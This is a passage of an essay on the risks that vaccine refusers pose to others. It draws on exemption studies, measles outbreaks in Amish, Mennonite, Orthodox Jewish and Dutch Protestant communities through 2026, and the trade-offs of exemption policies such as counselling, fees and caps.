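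The other 3 of the 15 are outsiders, of whom only 1 percent are susceptible, so each sick refuser infects 0.03 outsiders on average. Across 5,000 refusers, that is about 150 outsiders infected directly. Each of them infects about 0.15 more outsiders, which raises the total to about 176. Both figures are slightly too high because they ignore the fall in the number of susceptible people as the outbreak spreads. Correcting for that gives about 139 direct infections and 159 in total.

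The way refusers mix can turn an outbreak of 9 cases into one of more than 5,000. Most of the additional harm falls on the refusers themselves, but the number of infected outsiders also rises from one or two to about 160. More separation would lower that number. If refusers made 95 percent of their contacts with one another, they would infect about 38 outsiders directly, and if they met nobody else, they would infect none. Evidence from actual outbreaks is needed to show whether real communities are ever that separate, and the 80 percent used here for contacts among refusers is only an illustration.

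### Studies of exempt children

American states have commonly granted *nonmedical exemptions* from their school vaccination rules, on religious or personal grounds. Researchers have used records of these exemptions to compare exempt children with vaccinated ones. Most of the resulting figures describe the danger to the exempt children. The danger to everyone else is harder to measure, and the evidence for it is weaker.

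Salmon, Haber and colleagues (1999), in *Health consequences of religious and philosophical exemptions from immunization laws*, studied measles cases among Americans aged 5 to 19 from 1985 to 1992. They took the cases from national surveillance and the number of exempt children from states' annual reports. Exempt children were 35 times as likely to catch measles as vaccinated children. The margin of error, 34 to 37, accounts for chance variation but not for mistakes in counting who was exempt.

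Salmon and colleagues used a mathematical model, rather than observed infections, to estimate the risk to others if the number of exempt people doubled. Measles among everyone else would rise by 5.5 percent if the mixing ratio between the two groups was 20 percent, by 18.6 percent if it was 40 percent, and by 30.8 percent if it was 60 percent. The increase in measles is more than five times as large at the highest ratio as at the lowest, and the model can't show which ratio is realistic.

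*Individual and community risks of measles and pertussis associated with personal exemptions* (Feikin, Lezotte and colleagues, 2000) covers every reported case of measles and pertussis (whooping cough) among Colorado children aged 3 to 18 from 1987 to 1998. Children exempt from vaccination were 22 times as likely as vaccinated children to catch measles and about 6 times as likely to catch pertussis.

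Vaccinated children had more measles and pertussis in counties with more vaccine exemptions, although the measles result was barely distinguishable from no effect. In schools that had pertussis outbreaks, 4.3 percent of students were exempt on average, compared with 1.5 percent in schools without outbreaks. Such comparisons can mislead, because places with many exemptions may differ in other ways, such as how readily doctors test for the disease.

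The most direct evidence of harm to others is that at least 11 percent of the vaccinated children who caught measles in outbreaks caught it from an exempt child. This figure is based on who infected whom rather than on a comparison between counties. It probably understates exempt children's part in the spread, because it leaves out vaccinated children infected later in a chain that an exempt child started.

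Omer, Pan and colleagues (2006), in *Nonmedical exemptions to school immunization requirements*, compared whole states, using exemption rates from 1991 to 2004 and pertussis cases from 1986 to 2004. In states that allowed personal-belief exemptions, the average exemption rate rose from 0.99 to 2.54 percent. After adjusting for demographic differences, they found pertussis was about 50 percent more common in states that granted exemptions easily. It was also about 50 percent more common in states that allowed personal-belief exemptions than in those that did not. Both estimates have wide margins of error, with lower ends of 10 percent and 3 percent respectively.

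The study didn't track whether the sick children were exempt, so we can't tell how much of that 50 percent is due to refusers. As a rough calculation, suppose 1 percent of children are exempt in one state and 2.5 percent in another, and exempt children have 6 times other children's risk of pertussis, as in Colorado. The exempt children's own illnesses would make pertussis only about 7 percent more common in the second state than in the first. The rest of a 50 percent gap would have to come from exempt children infecting others, differences between the states that the adjustment missed, or a much higher risk among exempt children than in Colorado.

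Some evidence supports the last possibility. Glanz, McClure and colleagues (2009) point out in *Parental Refusal of Pertussis Vaccination Is Associated With an Increased Risk* that all three earlier studies relied on cases reported to health departments and estimated the population at risk from school records and census data. Many children with an exemption have had some or all of their vaccines. Up to a quarter of nonmedical exemptions may exist because signing a form was easier than getting the child vaccinated or finding the records, according to *Vaccination Coverage Among Children in Kindergarten*, the federal survey for 2013–14. Counting these children as refusers makes refusal look safer than it is.

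Glanz and colleagues avoided the problem by reading medical charts at a Colorado health plan. They compared 156 children who had laboratory-confirmed pertussis with 595 similar children who did not. Parents had refused the vaccine for 18 of the sick children, or 12 percent, and for 3 of the others, or 0.5 percent. The odds ratio is about 23, but because the comparison group included only 3 refusers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 78. When children came in with colds, doctors were about three times as likely to test the unvaccinated ones for pertussis, which would inflate the ratio. But unvaccinated children came to the clinic less often, which would lower it.

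Glanz and colleagues attribute 11 percent of all pertussis cases in the health plan to refusal. These cases were among the refusers' own children. The figure from the earlier study of the Colorado measles outbreaks was also 11 percent, but it counted vaccinated children whom an exempt child had infected. A parent deciding whether to refuse therefore needs the health-plan figure, while neighbours who want to know what refusers owe them need the measles figure.

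### A forecast of falling coverage

*Modeling Reemergence of Vaccine-Eliminated Infectious Diseases Under Declining Vaccination in the US* (Kiang, Bubar and colleagues, 2025) simulated 25 years of infections in every American state. In the model, infected travellers keep bringing the diseases in, and how far they spread depends on how many people in the state are immune. At the vaccination rates of 2004 to 2023, measles became endemic again in 83 percent of the simulations, after about 21 years on average. "Endemic" here means that, for 12 months, each case infects an average of at least one other person (Scientific American, *See the Dramatic Consequences of Vaccination Rates Teetering on a 'Knife's Edge'*).

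The model projects about 851,000 measles cases over the 25 years at those rates. A 5 percent increase in vaccination lowers this to 5,800, and a 10 percent decline raises it to 11.1 million. The threshold formula predicts that small shifts in coverage will have such large effects in a country close to the threshold. In the 2024–25 school year, 92.5 percent of American kindergartners had received the measles vaccine, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nonmedical vaccine exemptions on the rise*, down from 95.2 percent before the pandemic.

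The forecast is less useful for judging refusers than for judging national policy, because it counts everyone who falls ill without separating refusers from others. Coverage also falls for reasons other than refusal, such as disrupted health services during the pandemic, which one of the researchers mentions in CIDRAP's *'On the precipice of disaster'*.

The model also leaves out emergency vaccination, changes in people's behaviour during outbreaks, and any tendency of unvaccinated people to mix with each other (AJMC, 2025). The first two omissions probably make the forecast too pessimistic, since parents and health departments react when children get sick. Omitting the mixing could make the forecast too high or too low, because such mixing lets outbreaks start where the average level of immunity would prevent them, but also keeps some infections inside the group.

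### Errors that hide the danger

In Texas, 94.3 percent of kindergartners had the measles vaccine in 2024–25, while in Gaines County, where a large outbreak struck in 2025, the figure was 82.0 percent, according to *Modeling the Impact of MMR Vaccination Strategies on Measles Outbreaks in Texas*. If those percentages stood for everyone's immunity and R0 was 15, each case would infect about 0.86 people at the state average and 2.7 in the county. An official who looked only at the state figure would expect outbreaks to fizzle out. (Kindergarten coverage is a rough guide to immunity, since adults may have had the vaccine or the disease.)

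National exemption figures have the same fault. Across more than 3,000 counties, the median rate of nonmedical exemptions rose from 0.6 percent in 2010–11 to 3.1 percent in 2023–24, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Nonmedical Exemptions to Vaccine Rose 2.5 Percentage Points From 2010 to 2024* (2026). The median doesn't show local extremes, such as the rates above 20 percent that Becker's Hospital Review reports in parts of Oregon and Utah. Because of such local variation, *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination* recommends that countries with high coverage focus on local targets. *Risk and Spatial Spread of a Measles Outbreak in Texas* offers a county-level model that uses records of travel between counties and could be applied to school districts if the data existed.

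The need for local figures depends on overall vaccination coverage. *The role of vaccination coverage, individual behaviors, and the public health response* describes research by Salathé and colleagues which found that clustering makes the most difference when overall coverage is close to the herd immunity threshold. If only half the population is immune, an outbreak will spread regardless of clustering, so average coverage is enough to show the danger.

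Officials can also dismiss a group because it is small. If 200 refusers at a school mixed in the same way as the 5,000 in the imaginary town, they would directly infect about 6 outsiders, which a health department might reasonably tolerate. But 25 such schools hold 5,000 refusers, and if measles reached them all, they would infect about 150 outsiders, roughly as many as the single large community would. A department that approves each school's request because 6 infections are too few to matter therefore accepts the combined risk. Courts face the same problem when deciding whether to weigh one exemption alone or all similar ones together. In a weakest-link case, such as a flood bank, even one exemption is too many because a single gap lets the water in.

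Vaccination can't protect everyone who wants protection, and assuming it can is the error most unfair to bystanders. *Vaccine refusal, mandatory immunization, and the risks of vaccine-preventable diseases* (2009) explains that children exempted from vaccination can infect people who had the vaccine but whose bodies did not respond. These children can also infect babies and sick people who can't have it.

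An average risk can look low enough to accept for the sake of other people's consciences even when some people face a much higher one. In the imaginary town, the outbreak infects about 159 of the 95,000 outsiders, or 1 in 600. But all 159 are among the 950 who are susceptible, so their risk is 1 in 6. The example also assumes that those 950 are spread evenly through the town, whereas many babies spend their days together in nurseries, where one infectious four-year-old could expose many of them in a morning.

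## Testing whether separate communities contain their own risk

If a community that lives apart endangered only itself, an adult's refusal of a vaccine would be much like refusing television, and outsiders would have little reason to object. In the imaginary town, refusers who met nobody else infected no outsiders. Real separate communities have had enough outbreaks to show how close they come to containing their own risk.

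The comparison below covers five measles outbreaks in such communities. The Ohio figures come from *A Measles Outbreak in an Underimmunized Amish Community in Ohio* (Gastañaduy, Budd and colleagues, 2016), the New York figures from *Consequences of Undervaccination* (Zucker, Rosen and colleagues, 2020), and the Dutch figures from *Large measles epidemic in the Netherlands* (Woudenberg, van Binnendijk and colleagues, 2017).

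| Outbreak | Community and vaccine coverage | Cases | Deaths | Cases outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2013–14 | Orthodox Protestants, about 60% | 2,700 | 1 | At most about 21% |
| Ohio, 2014 | 32,630 Amish; 14% in affected households | 383 | 0 | About 1% |
| New York City, 2018–19 | Orthodox Jews; 79.5% of Williamsburg children aged 1 to 4 | 649 | 0 | 6.6% |
| Texas, 2025 | Mennonites; 82% of Gaines County kindergartners | 762 | 2 | Unknown |
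| Pennsylvania, 2026 (to 1 December) | Lancaster County Amish, about 25% | 1,679 | 9 | Unknown |

In the imaginary town, where 80 percent of refusers' contacts were with one another, outsiders made up about 3 percent of cases. Their share was lower in Ohio and higher in New York, so the illustration was close to the real outbreaks. Judged only by local infections, these communities contained most of their own risk. That claim looks weaker when one also considers where the virus spread next and who paid to stop it.

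### From one separate community to another

A community that lives apart from its neighbours can still spread disease through its contacts elsewhere. In 1978 polio broke out in the Netherlands among orthodox Protestants, many of whom refuse vaccination because they think it shows a lack of trust in God. There were 110 cases. Travellers between related churches carried the virus to Canada, where 11 people fell ill. In early 1979 it reached the Amish in Pennsylvania and then in other states, and it paralysed ten people in the United States, nearly all of them unvaccinated Amish. Laboratories later matched the virus from all three countries.

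Polio paralyses only about 1 in 200 people it infects, so ten paralysed patients suggest roughly 2,000 infections. Vaccination protected most of the Amish families' neighbours. Health officials also offered the vaccine to Amish settlements, and many families accepted.

Measles took a similar route 35 years later. The Dutch Bible Belt, a strip of towns running from the southwest of the Netherlands to the northeast, has roughly 250,000 orthodox Protestants. Measles appeared there in May 2013, and by the following spring the same virus had caused more than 400 cases in British Columbia, mostly in a religious community with Dutch ties. The church's family connections would have been a better guide than geography for Canadian health officials trying to predict where the next outbreak would come from.

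Of the 2,700 Dutch measles patients, 2,135 were unvaccinated for religious reasons. The other 565 include vaccinated members of the same churches and people whose reasons nobody recorded, so people outside those churches probably made up less than 21 percent of patients. One patient, a 17-year-old girl, died. The government offered an early dose to babies aged 6 to 14 months in places with low coverage, so some babies whose families had not refused vaccination received an extra injection. *Economic Costs of Measles Outbreak in the Netherlands* (Suijkerbuijk et al., 2015) estimated the total cost at $4.7 million.

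Woudenberg and colleagues concluded that the orthodox Protestant community is too small to keep measles circulating permanently. A new epidemic can start only when someone brings the infection back in, after enough unvaccinated children have grown up since the last one. Outsiders and travellers therefore endanger the refusers too, although the refusers could remove most of that danger by vaccinating.

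### Ohio and New York

In 2014 unvaccinated Amish men returned to Ohio from typhoon relief work in the Philippines and brought measles home. Doctors first mistook it for dengue fever, which gave the disease time to spread. About two-thirds of the infections happened inside households.

Only about 1 percent of the settlement caught measles. If 14 percent of the Amish had been immune and R0 were 15, each early case would have infected about 13 people, and nearly everyone would have fallen ill. The outbreak was smaller probably in part because the 14 percent describes only the affected households, and the rest of the settlement had more immunity. Keeping patients at home, quarantining susceptible people who had met them, and vaccinating more than 10,000 people in about four months also helped.

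Outsiders accounted for only about four of the 383 cases. Vaccination coverage in the general Ohio population was above 88 percent, so an infected Amish man who went to a hardware store would mostly have met people who couldn't catch the disease. Both the community's separation and the outsiders' vaccinations limited the spillover, the harm that starts inside a refusing group and reaches people outside it.

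The New York City outbreak began in autumn 2018, when an unvaccinated child caught measles in Israel and returned to Brooklyn. Most Orthodox Jews vaccinate their children, and many rabbis urged them to. But families who refused vaccines or had fallen behind on them were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, and nearly three-quarters of the patients lived in one of these, Williamsburg. About 43 of the 649 patients were not Orthodox. Twenty people needed intensive care, but nobody died.

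Zucker and colleagues also report that the city's health department assigned 559 people, 7 percent of its staff, to the outbreak and spent more than $8.4 million. That is about $13,000 per case, compared with about $1,700 in the Netherlands, although the two estimates cover different things. Taxpayers who never met an infected child paid nearly all of it. A rule based only on infections among outsiders would leave out this cost.

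### Texas, Canada and Mexico in 2025

Measles broke out in January 2025 among Mennonites in Gaines County, Texas. Nobody has established how it got there. The county had 414 of the outbreak's 762 cases. Nearly half were elsewhere, but a patient's county doesn't reliably indicate their religion, and Texas did not publish how many patients were Mennonite. Two unvaccinated Mennonite girls, aged six and eight, died. An unvaccinated adult with measles also died in neighbouring New Mexico.

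Health officials traced much of the spread of measles in Canada to a gathering in New Brunswick in autumn 2024, which Mennonite guests from other provinces attended. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026) counted 5,436 Canadian cases in 2025 and two deaths, both of babies who had caught measles before birth.

The worst consequences were in Mexico. An unvaccinated Mennonite boy from the state of Chihuahua fell ill after visiting relatives in Gaines County. Measles spread through the Mennonite colonies there and then among the Indigenous workers who pick crops and pack cheese for them, many of whom live far from a hospital. PAHO counted 6,428 cases and 24 deaths in Mexico in 2025. It reported that 22 of the 29 people who died of measles in the Americas that year were Indigenous. Only five of the 29 died outside Mexico, so at least 17 Indigenous people died in Mexico.

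Some of them may have caught it through chains of infection that didn't involve the Mennonites. Even so, this is the strongest evidence against the idea that separate communities endanger only themselves. The Mennonites of Chihuahua keep their own language, schools and churches, but they depend on hired labour. The people they hired had less protection and worse medical care than an Ohio shopkeeper, and outsiders suffered far more harm in Mexico than in the United States.

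### Pennsylvania in 2026

In late April 2026, three people with measles arrived at a hospital in Lebanon County, Pennsylvania, and contact tracers soon found eight more cases. The infection then reached Ephrata Mennonite School in Lancaster County, where fewer than half of the 27 kindergartners were immune, according to Mon Valley Independent's *In Pennsylvania, measles cases are rising* (2026). A man at the school named Good had vaccinated his own children but had seen more and more parents opt out of vaccination over the past ten years. He spoke with the state health department almost immediately.

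The prompt call did not stop the outbreak. Pennsylvania Department of Health (2026) figures show that the state had 139 cases for the year by late July and 624 by the second week of September. By late October there were more than 1,350, over a third of them in Lancaster County, and five people had died. *The Measles Outbreak Is Even Bigger Than You Think* (Fiorillo, 2026) reports 1,679 cases, 340 hospitalisations and nine deaths as of 1 December. Twenter (2026), in *Pennsylvania reports 9th measles death as outbreak tops 1,600 cases*, reported that it is the largest American outbreak of the year.

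Pennsylvania had gone 35 years without a measles death before nine people died. State officials said all nine were unvaccinated or too young for the vaccine (Inquisitr, *Pennsylvania health department confirms 9th measles-linked death*, 2026). Anabaptist World identified two of them as Amish infants. Even if a community's refusal endangers only its own members, those members include babies who did not choose to refuse.

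#### How many people caught it

The official count is too low by an unknown amount. ABC News' *As a measles outbreak hits Pennsylvania Amish country, more show openness* (2026), which carries Smith and Ungar's reporting, quotes community leaders who call the count a big underestimate because many patients never see a doctor. Fiorillo describes a woman who was staying next door to an Amish couple and asked whether their five children were away at camp. All five were at home with measles.

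Paul Offit, a vaccine scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated the real total for Fiorillo from the number of deaths. If measles kills 1 in 1,000 patients, nine deaths imply about 9,000 cases, and Offit puts the number between 9,000 and 10,000.

That range is much too narrow. Fiorillo notes that the death rate may be 3 in 1,000, which would imply 3,000 cases, while the rate Giubilini gives for rich countries, 1 in 5,000, would imply 45,000. Even if the rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, nine deaths are so few that, given chance variation, they are compatible with anything from about 4,000 to 17,000 cases. The state calls the deaths "measles-associated", which doesn't necessarily mean that measles caused them, and state and federal health leaders argued publicly about the first two, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Pennsylvania's measles deaths announcement sparks doubts, conflict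 with RFK* (2026).

Estimating from hospital records gives a different answer. *Two People Have Died of Measles in Pennsylvania* (Mosbergen, 2026) reports that about one in four people with measles goes to hospital. At that rate, 340 hospitalisations would mean only 1,360 cases, fewer than the state has confirmed. But doctors mostly see the sicker patients, so the one-in-four figure probably overstates the risk of hospitalisation. Families who avoid doctors may also avoid hospitals. The total seems likely to be several thousand cases, but a more exact figure would be a guess.

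The undercount also distorts any estimate of spillover. Outsiders who get a rash are more likely to see a doctor than Amish farmers are, so official records probably overstate the outsiders' share of cases.

#### Contact with outsiders

Plain families often meet their neighbours, for instance at a large outdoor market in Ephrata. Anne-Marie Derrico is chief medical officer of Union Community Care, a nonprofit with clinics across Lancaster County. She told Smith and Ungar of the Associated Press that Plain patients also come into the city, where some other residents don't vaccinate their children either.

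It is much less clear how often these meetings led to infection. Pennsylvania has not published the share of patients who belong to Plain communities. Nearly two-thirds of the cases by late October were outside Lancaster County, but Amish families live in many other counties, including Centre and Clinton, where the eighth and ninth people to die had lived. Measles reached 46 counties, but it could have spread largely from one Plain settlement to another, as polio did in 1979.

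The outbreak has burdened even outsiders who did not catch measles. One couple from outside the Plain community, who often take their 10-month-old son to farmers' markets, had him vaccinated early because they were frightened. About 200 state health staff were working on the outbreak by November, according to WHP 580's *More Measles Cases Reported In PA* (2026).

#### Habit and second thoughts

Steven Nolt, a historian of the Amish at Elizabethtown College, points out that Amish doctrine does not forbid vaccination. Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite who used to run a medical centre in New Holland, told Smith and Ungar that most families' reason for not vaccinating was simply "we never did before, and we came through all right." Going unvaccinated was fairly safe while measles was rare, because the vaccinated people around these families kept the virus away. It stopped being safe when measles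 returned, but families with no fixed objection could then change their minds.

Illness in the family has led some Plain people to get vaccinated, but not others. One farmer got the vaccine after his adult brothers and sisters began falling ill, since he had vegetables to harvest and tobacco to pick. Ephraim Zook, an Amish farmer, nursed his young twins through measles and still opposes vaccines, because he and his wife "just felt that measles is a natural thing."

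Mosbergen cites a vaccination rate of 25 percent among Lancaster County's Amish, while WHP 580, summarising an NPR report, says about a third of Amish families in the region vaccinate their children. Both figures may be right, because a family can vaccinate some of its children and not others. On either figure, most people in the community are unprotected unless they have already had measles.

### The loss of elimination status

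The United States lost its measles elimination status on 17 November 2026, after 26 years, according to ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026). A country loses this status when the same strain circulates for 12 months or more. Canada had lost its status a year earlier (PAHO, 2025). According to Inquisitr's *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status* (2026), Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs on the same day as the United States.

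The Plain communities are not solely to blame. Pennsylvania's outbreak was less than seven months old at the time, so it can't account for 12 months of continuous spread. The state had reported about 1,500 of the country's 5,412 cases for the year, or 28 percent, and not all of those patients were Plain. Officials counted 48 outbreaks in 2026, including large ones in Wisconsin, Minnesota and Indiana. South Carolina, Utah and Arizona had sustained outbreaks the year before. The Gaines County outbreak helped start the resurgence, but it would have spread to fewer places in a better-vaccinated country.

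Vaccination coverage among American kindergartners has fallen from about 95 percent before the pandemic to 92.4 percent in 2025–26, according to Mosbergen. The latest figure was about 93 percent in Pennsylvania and under 88 percent in Lancaster County. Nationally, nearly 300,000 kindergartners are unprotected. Even if one in 25 of North America's 421,200 Amish were of kindergarten age and none had the vaccine, they would number about 17,000, less than 6 percent of that total. Conservative Mennonites would add some more, but most unprotected children belong to families that accept modern technology such as cars and television.

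This decline also increases the risk that a refusing community poses to its neighbours. In the imaginary town, only 1 percent of outsiders were susceptible, so each infected outsider passed measles to about 0.15 others and the chains soon died out. With 92.4 percent of children vaccinated and a vaccine that works in 97 percent of those who receive it, about 10 percent of children are susceptible. If that were true of outsiders generally, each infected outsider would infect about 1.5 others, and measles could spread among them even if the refusers infected no one else. The same Amish settlement, with the same habits, is therefore more dangerous to its neighbours in 2026 than it was in 2014, and much of the increase comes from the neighbours' own lower vaccination rate.

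### What slowed the outbreaks

Ohio had the most success with voluntary measures. Its health workers vaccinated more than 10,000 people around a settlement of 32,630, and Amish families largely cooperated with isolation and quarantine.

Pennsylvania's outreach has won trust more slowly. *How word of mouth is helping an Amish community's fight against measles* (Godoy, 2026) describes the work of nurse Dale Weiser, who has led vaccinations in Amish homes since August in Chester County, next to Lancaster. County officials visit church leaders and Amish businesses first and let the news spread by word of mouth. Weiser had given more than 400 doses by November. Union Community Care's small clinics for Plain families had given about 450, and the state's pop-up clinics in the Lancaster and Lebanon area had given more than 430 by June, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Health.

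Those efforts add up to roughly 1,300 doses. The Lancaster settlement has more than 40,000 Amish, and if a quarter are vaccinated, about 30,000 are not. The real number of doses is higher, because the total leaves out those given by family doctors and later state clinics, but it would have to be many times higher to match Ohio's. Trusted local clinics persuade people whom a general campaign doesn't reach. But they work one household at a time, and measles spreads faster than that, so they would do more good if they opened years before an outbreak.

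New York City combined persuasion with force. It ran clinics and worked with rabbis and Orthodox health workers, but it also barred unvaccinated children from religious schools in the worst-hit areas and, in April 2019, ordered people in parts of Williamsburg to vaccinate or face a fine. Coverage among Williamsburg's young children rose from 79.5 to 91.1 percent. Nobody can say how much of that rise came from the fines and how much from the clinics, or from parents' fear of the disease. Keeping unvaccinated children out of school does seem to have mattered, since the city linked more than 40 cases to a single school that let them in against its orders. (New York State also repealed its religious exemption that June, when the outbreak was already waning.)

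In March 2019, Rockland County, north of the city, went further and banned unvaccinated children from public places, including shops and houses of worship. A judge blocked the ban within two weeks, so it had very little time to prevent infections.

Strict measures can also make the next outbreak harder to control. Attitudes to vaccines in Plain communities have changed over the years, and Smith and Ungar report that they most recently became less favorable in reaction to the strict rules of the COVID-19 pandemic. Health workers need these families to answer the door and name the people they have met. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, officials in Chester County were struggling to track cases in July partly because some people who had been near an infected person would not cooperate.

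## Setting the terms of an exemption

Most American parents who refuse a vaccine have to obtain a school exemption form but never face a fine or quarantine order. Each state decides how hard the form is to get. In 2023–24, the share of kindergartners exempt from at least one required vaccine ranged from under 0.1 percent in West Virginia, which accepts only medical reasons, to 14.3 percent in Idaho, according to *Coverage with Selected Vaccines and Exemption Rates Among Children in Kindergarten*. Some of that gap reflects who lives in each state, but exemption rates have usually changed when states changed their rules.

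From loosest to strictest, a state can ask for a signed form, ask for a new one every year, require a counselling visit, charge a fee or withhold a benefit, keep exempt children home during outbreaks, cap the exemptions in each school, or grant none except for medical reasons. It can also combine several of these.

### Forms and renewals

Letting parents claim an exemption by signing a form costs the state almost nothing and spares them from defending their beliefs to an official. It also gives the school a list of unvaccinated children, which the health department will need quickly if measles arrives. But signing can be easier than vaccinating. Michigan parents used to need only to sign a waiver at the school. Norm Hess, who heads an association of the state's local health departments, described their reasoning as "I'm just going to sign a waiver and be done with it" (Michigan Public, *Michigan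 found a way to reduce school vaccine waivers. Until it backfired*, 2026).

Yearly renewal is aimed at these families, giving them 13 occasions to reconsider instead of one between kindergarten and the end of high school. New York requires doctors to reissue medical exemptions every year, but its former religious exemption covered all vaccines for as long as the child was enrolled, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Miller v. McDonald* (2d Cir. 2026). A religious conviction can end as easily as a medical condition, so there was a good case for requiring yearly renewal of both exemptions. Renewal won't change much for devout families, who will sign every year.

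A few parents object even to filing a waiver. Andrew Eberly, a Michigan father, refused because a waiver "forces parents like me to register personal health decisions" with a state he distrusts. He is asking for more than the freedom to refuse vaccination. If nobody knows which children are unvaccinated, officials can't warn their families or keep them apart from an infected classmate, so it seems reasonable for neighbours to ask for at least a record.

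### Counselling visits

In 2011, Washington had the highest vaccine exemption rate in the country, at 6.2 percent, including 5.8 percent for nonmedical reasons (Krisberg, 2018). That year the state began requiring a licensed health care provider to sign each exemption certificate, confirming that they had discussed the benefits and risks of vaccines with the parent. *Exemptions From Mandatory Immunization After Legally Mandated Parental Counseling*, by Omer, Allen and colleagues, used records from 1997–98 to 2013–14 and found that exemption rates fell by 40 percent, or 2.9 percentage points, after the requirement took effect. Exempt children also became less clustered.

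Michigan tried something similar in January 2015 but sent parents to the local health department for an education session. *Evaluating Michigan's Administrative Rule Change on Nonmedical Vaccine Exemptions* (Masters, Zelner and colleagues, 2021) reports that nonmedical exemptions fell by 32 percent at once and then rose by 26 percent by 2018, so for every 100 exemptions before the rule, there were 68 just after it and about 86 by 2018. The geographic clusters of exemptions mostly stayed in the same places.

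Washington's rule may have worked better because parents trust their own doctor more than a county official. But the Washington records end three school years after the change, and Michigan's rule would also have looked fairly successful if it had been tracked for only that long.

It is also unclear that counselling persuades anyone. Omer and colleagues acknowledge that the extra trouble of getting an exemption may explain the fall, and *Normalizing inconvenience to promote childhood vaccination* describes inconvenience as the way Michigan's rule works. Juan Marquez, medical director for two Michigan counties that issued 10,000 waivers in ten years, told Michigan Public that the sessions changed perhaps one or two minds. (Parents who vaccinated to avoid the session never met the nurses, so Marquez couldn't count them.)

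An inconvenient exemption process separates indifferent families from determined ones without requiring an official to judge anyone's beliefs. But it also favors parents with more free time, since weekday appointments are harder for those who work shifts.

In Michigan the session eventually stopped working. After the pandemic, parents shouted at the nurses, and Marquez says that resentment of the sessions has made it harder to trace measles contacts. Livingston County replaced the session with a 20-minute online course, though parents still had to come in for a signature. State officials feared a rush of requests, but waivers there rose no faster than elsewhere. By then the session was apparently deterring few parents beyond those whom the trip alone would have deterred. About a third of Michigan's 83 counties have now made the same change.

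### Paying to refuse

Australian parents could once keep their family benefits by registering as conscientious objectors after counselling from a medical provider. In 2013, a government report showed that vaccination coverage was as low as 50 percent in some areas, and the media began campaigning on the issue, according to *Convergence on Coercion*. The federal "No Jab, No Pay" law removed the exemption for conscientious objectors in January 2016. Families now lose childcare subsidies and some tax benefits unless their children are fully vaccinated, catching up or medically exempt. Five states also have "No Jab, No Play" laws, which restrict unvaccinated children's access to childcare.

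In *The Impact of the No Jab No Play*, Burns, Bhoyroo and colleagues (2023) reviewed ten evaluations of these laws and found small gains. In Victoria, coverage rose by 3.3 to 3.7 percent between 2016 and 2020, depending on the age group, but Australian coverage had already been rising for years. The estimated effect of No Jab, No Play was only about 1 percent in an evaluation that used the states' different starting dates. At one rural practice, the catch-up vaccination rate rose from 6.1 percent before No Jab, No Pay to 9.2 percent in 2016, then fell to 7.8 percent in 2017.

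The laws influenced poorer families more than richer ones. Of 31 non-vaccinating parents interviewed in northern New South Wales, 26 said the financial penalty hardly affected them. Some earned too much to receive the payments, and others rarely used childcare. Withdrawing benefits therefore puts more pressure on poorer people who may only need a nearby clinic than on well-off people who have decided against vaccination. *Public values to guide childhood vaccination mandates* reports that Australian citizens' juries disagreed about the penalty. Most jurors in Canberra and Cairns thought it unfair to poor families, while most in Launceston and Melbourne supported it. Supporters argued that cutting a parent's income was better than restricting a child's education.

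#### What a fair fee would be

A fee could instead reflect the danger that refusers create. In the imaginary town, 5,000 refusers who mix mostly with one another cause about 176 cases among outsiders in an outbreak. Suppose each of those cases costs $40,000, an illustrative figure, and an outbreak has a 5 percent chance of happening each year:

176 × $40,000 × 0.05 ÷ 5,000 = about $70 per refuser per year

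The cost per case can come from the New York City and Dutch measles outbreaks instead.

| Cases the fee covers | Cost per case | Yearly fee per refuser |
|---|---|---|
| 176 outsiders | $40,000 (illustrative) | $70 |
| 176 outsiders | $13,000 (New York City) | $23 |
| 176 outsiders | $1,700 (Netherlands) | $3 |
| All 5,176 people | $13,000 (New York City) | $673 |

The last row adds the refusers' own cases, which taxpayers also pay to contain. It probably overstates the bill, since the cost per case should fall in such a large outbreak. New York's figure leaves out patients' suffering, and including it would raise the fee. The yearly chance of an outbreak is also uncertain. If it were 20 percent instead of 5, every fee in the table would be four times as high.

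The fee also depends on where refusers live and whom they meet. If the same 5,000 refusers were scattered evenly through the town, an outbreak would infect one or two outsiders, and the $70 fee would fall below a dollar. A fee that matched the risk would therefore charge a family more for belonging to a close-knit church, which many people would see as a tax on religion. A flat fee would avoid that problem but overcharge refusers who live scattered through the town.

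#### Whether a fee turns a duty into a purchase

The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $3) for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late pickups roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine some weeks later. One explanation is that parents had felt they owed it to the teachers to come on time, and the fine made the extra minutes seem like a service they could buy.

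A fee for refusing vaccines could have the same effect, though probably not on devout refusers, who would refuse at any price. The concern is parents who vaccinate mainly because everyone is supposed to. A $70 fee may be less than they would lose by taking a morning off work to go to the clinic, and paying it might ease their conscience.

Australian coverage rose after No Jab, No Pay, which suggests that a penalty doesn't always backfire. But Australia's penalty could be much larger than the Haifa fine, and the government also abolished conscientious objector status, so it never presented the lost money as the price of a permitted choice. Still, in a national survey, 1.2 percent of parents said the law made them less likely to consider vaccination, and 2.6 percent said it had prompted them to vaccinate. A state that wants a fee would be wise to test it in a few districts first, because the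 Haifa parents did not go back to their old habits when the fine ended.

### Exclusion during outbreaks, and caps

Keeping unvaccinated children home during an outbreak restricts them only while the danger is present. A federal appeals court allowed New York City to do this during a chickenpox outbreak. The rule is also easy to explain to parents, who can agree to it when they sign the exemption form.

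But exclusion starts late, because a child with measles is infectious for about four days before the rash appears. Classmates may have caught it before anyone calls the health department. Exclusion also works worst where the danger is greatest. A school with five exempt pupils can send them home and stay open, but the Amish schools in the *Miller* case, where nearly every pupil is unvaccinated, would have to close. The children would still meet at home and at church.

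A cap on exemptions is meant to prevent outbreaks. If 96.2 percent of people must take the measles vaccine to reach the herd-immunity threshold, a school of 500 can have at most 19 unvaccinated children, including any with medical reasons.

The average American school could nearly manage this. In 2023–24, 3.1 percent of kindergartners had nonmedical exemptions and 0.2 percent had medical ones, together less than the 3.8 percent available. But another 4.0 percent had neither an exemption nor a record of full measles vaccination, and that group alone exceeds the allowance. A school that got these children vaccinated, or found their records, could often accommodate its objectors without falling below the threshold.

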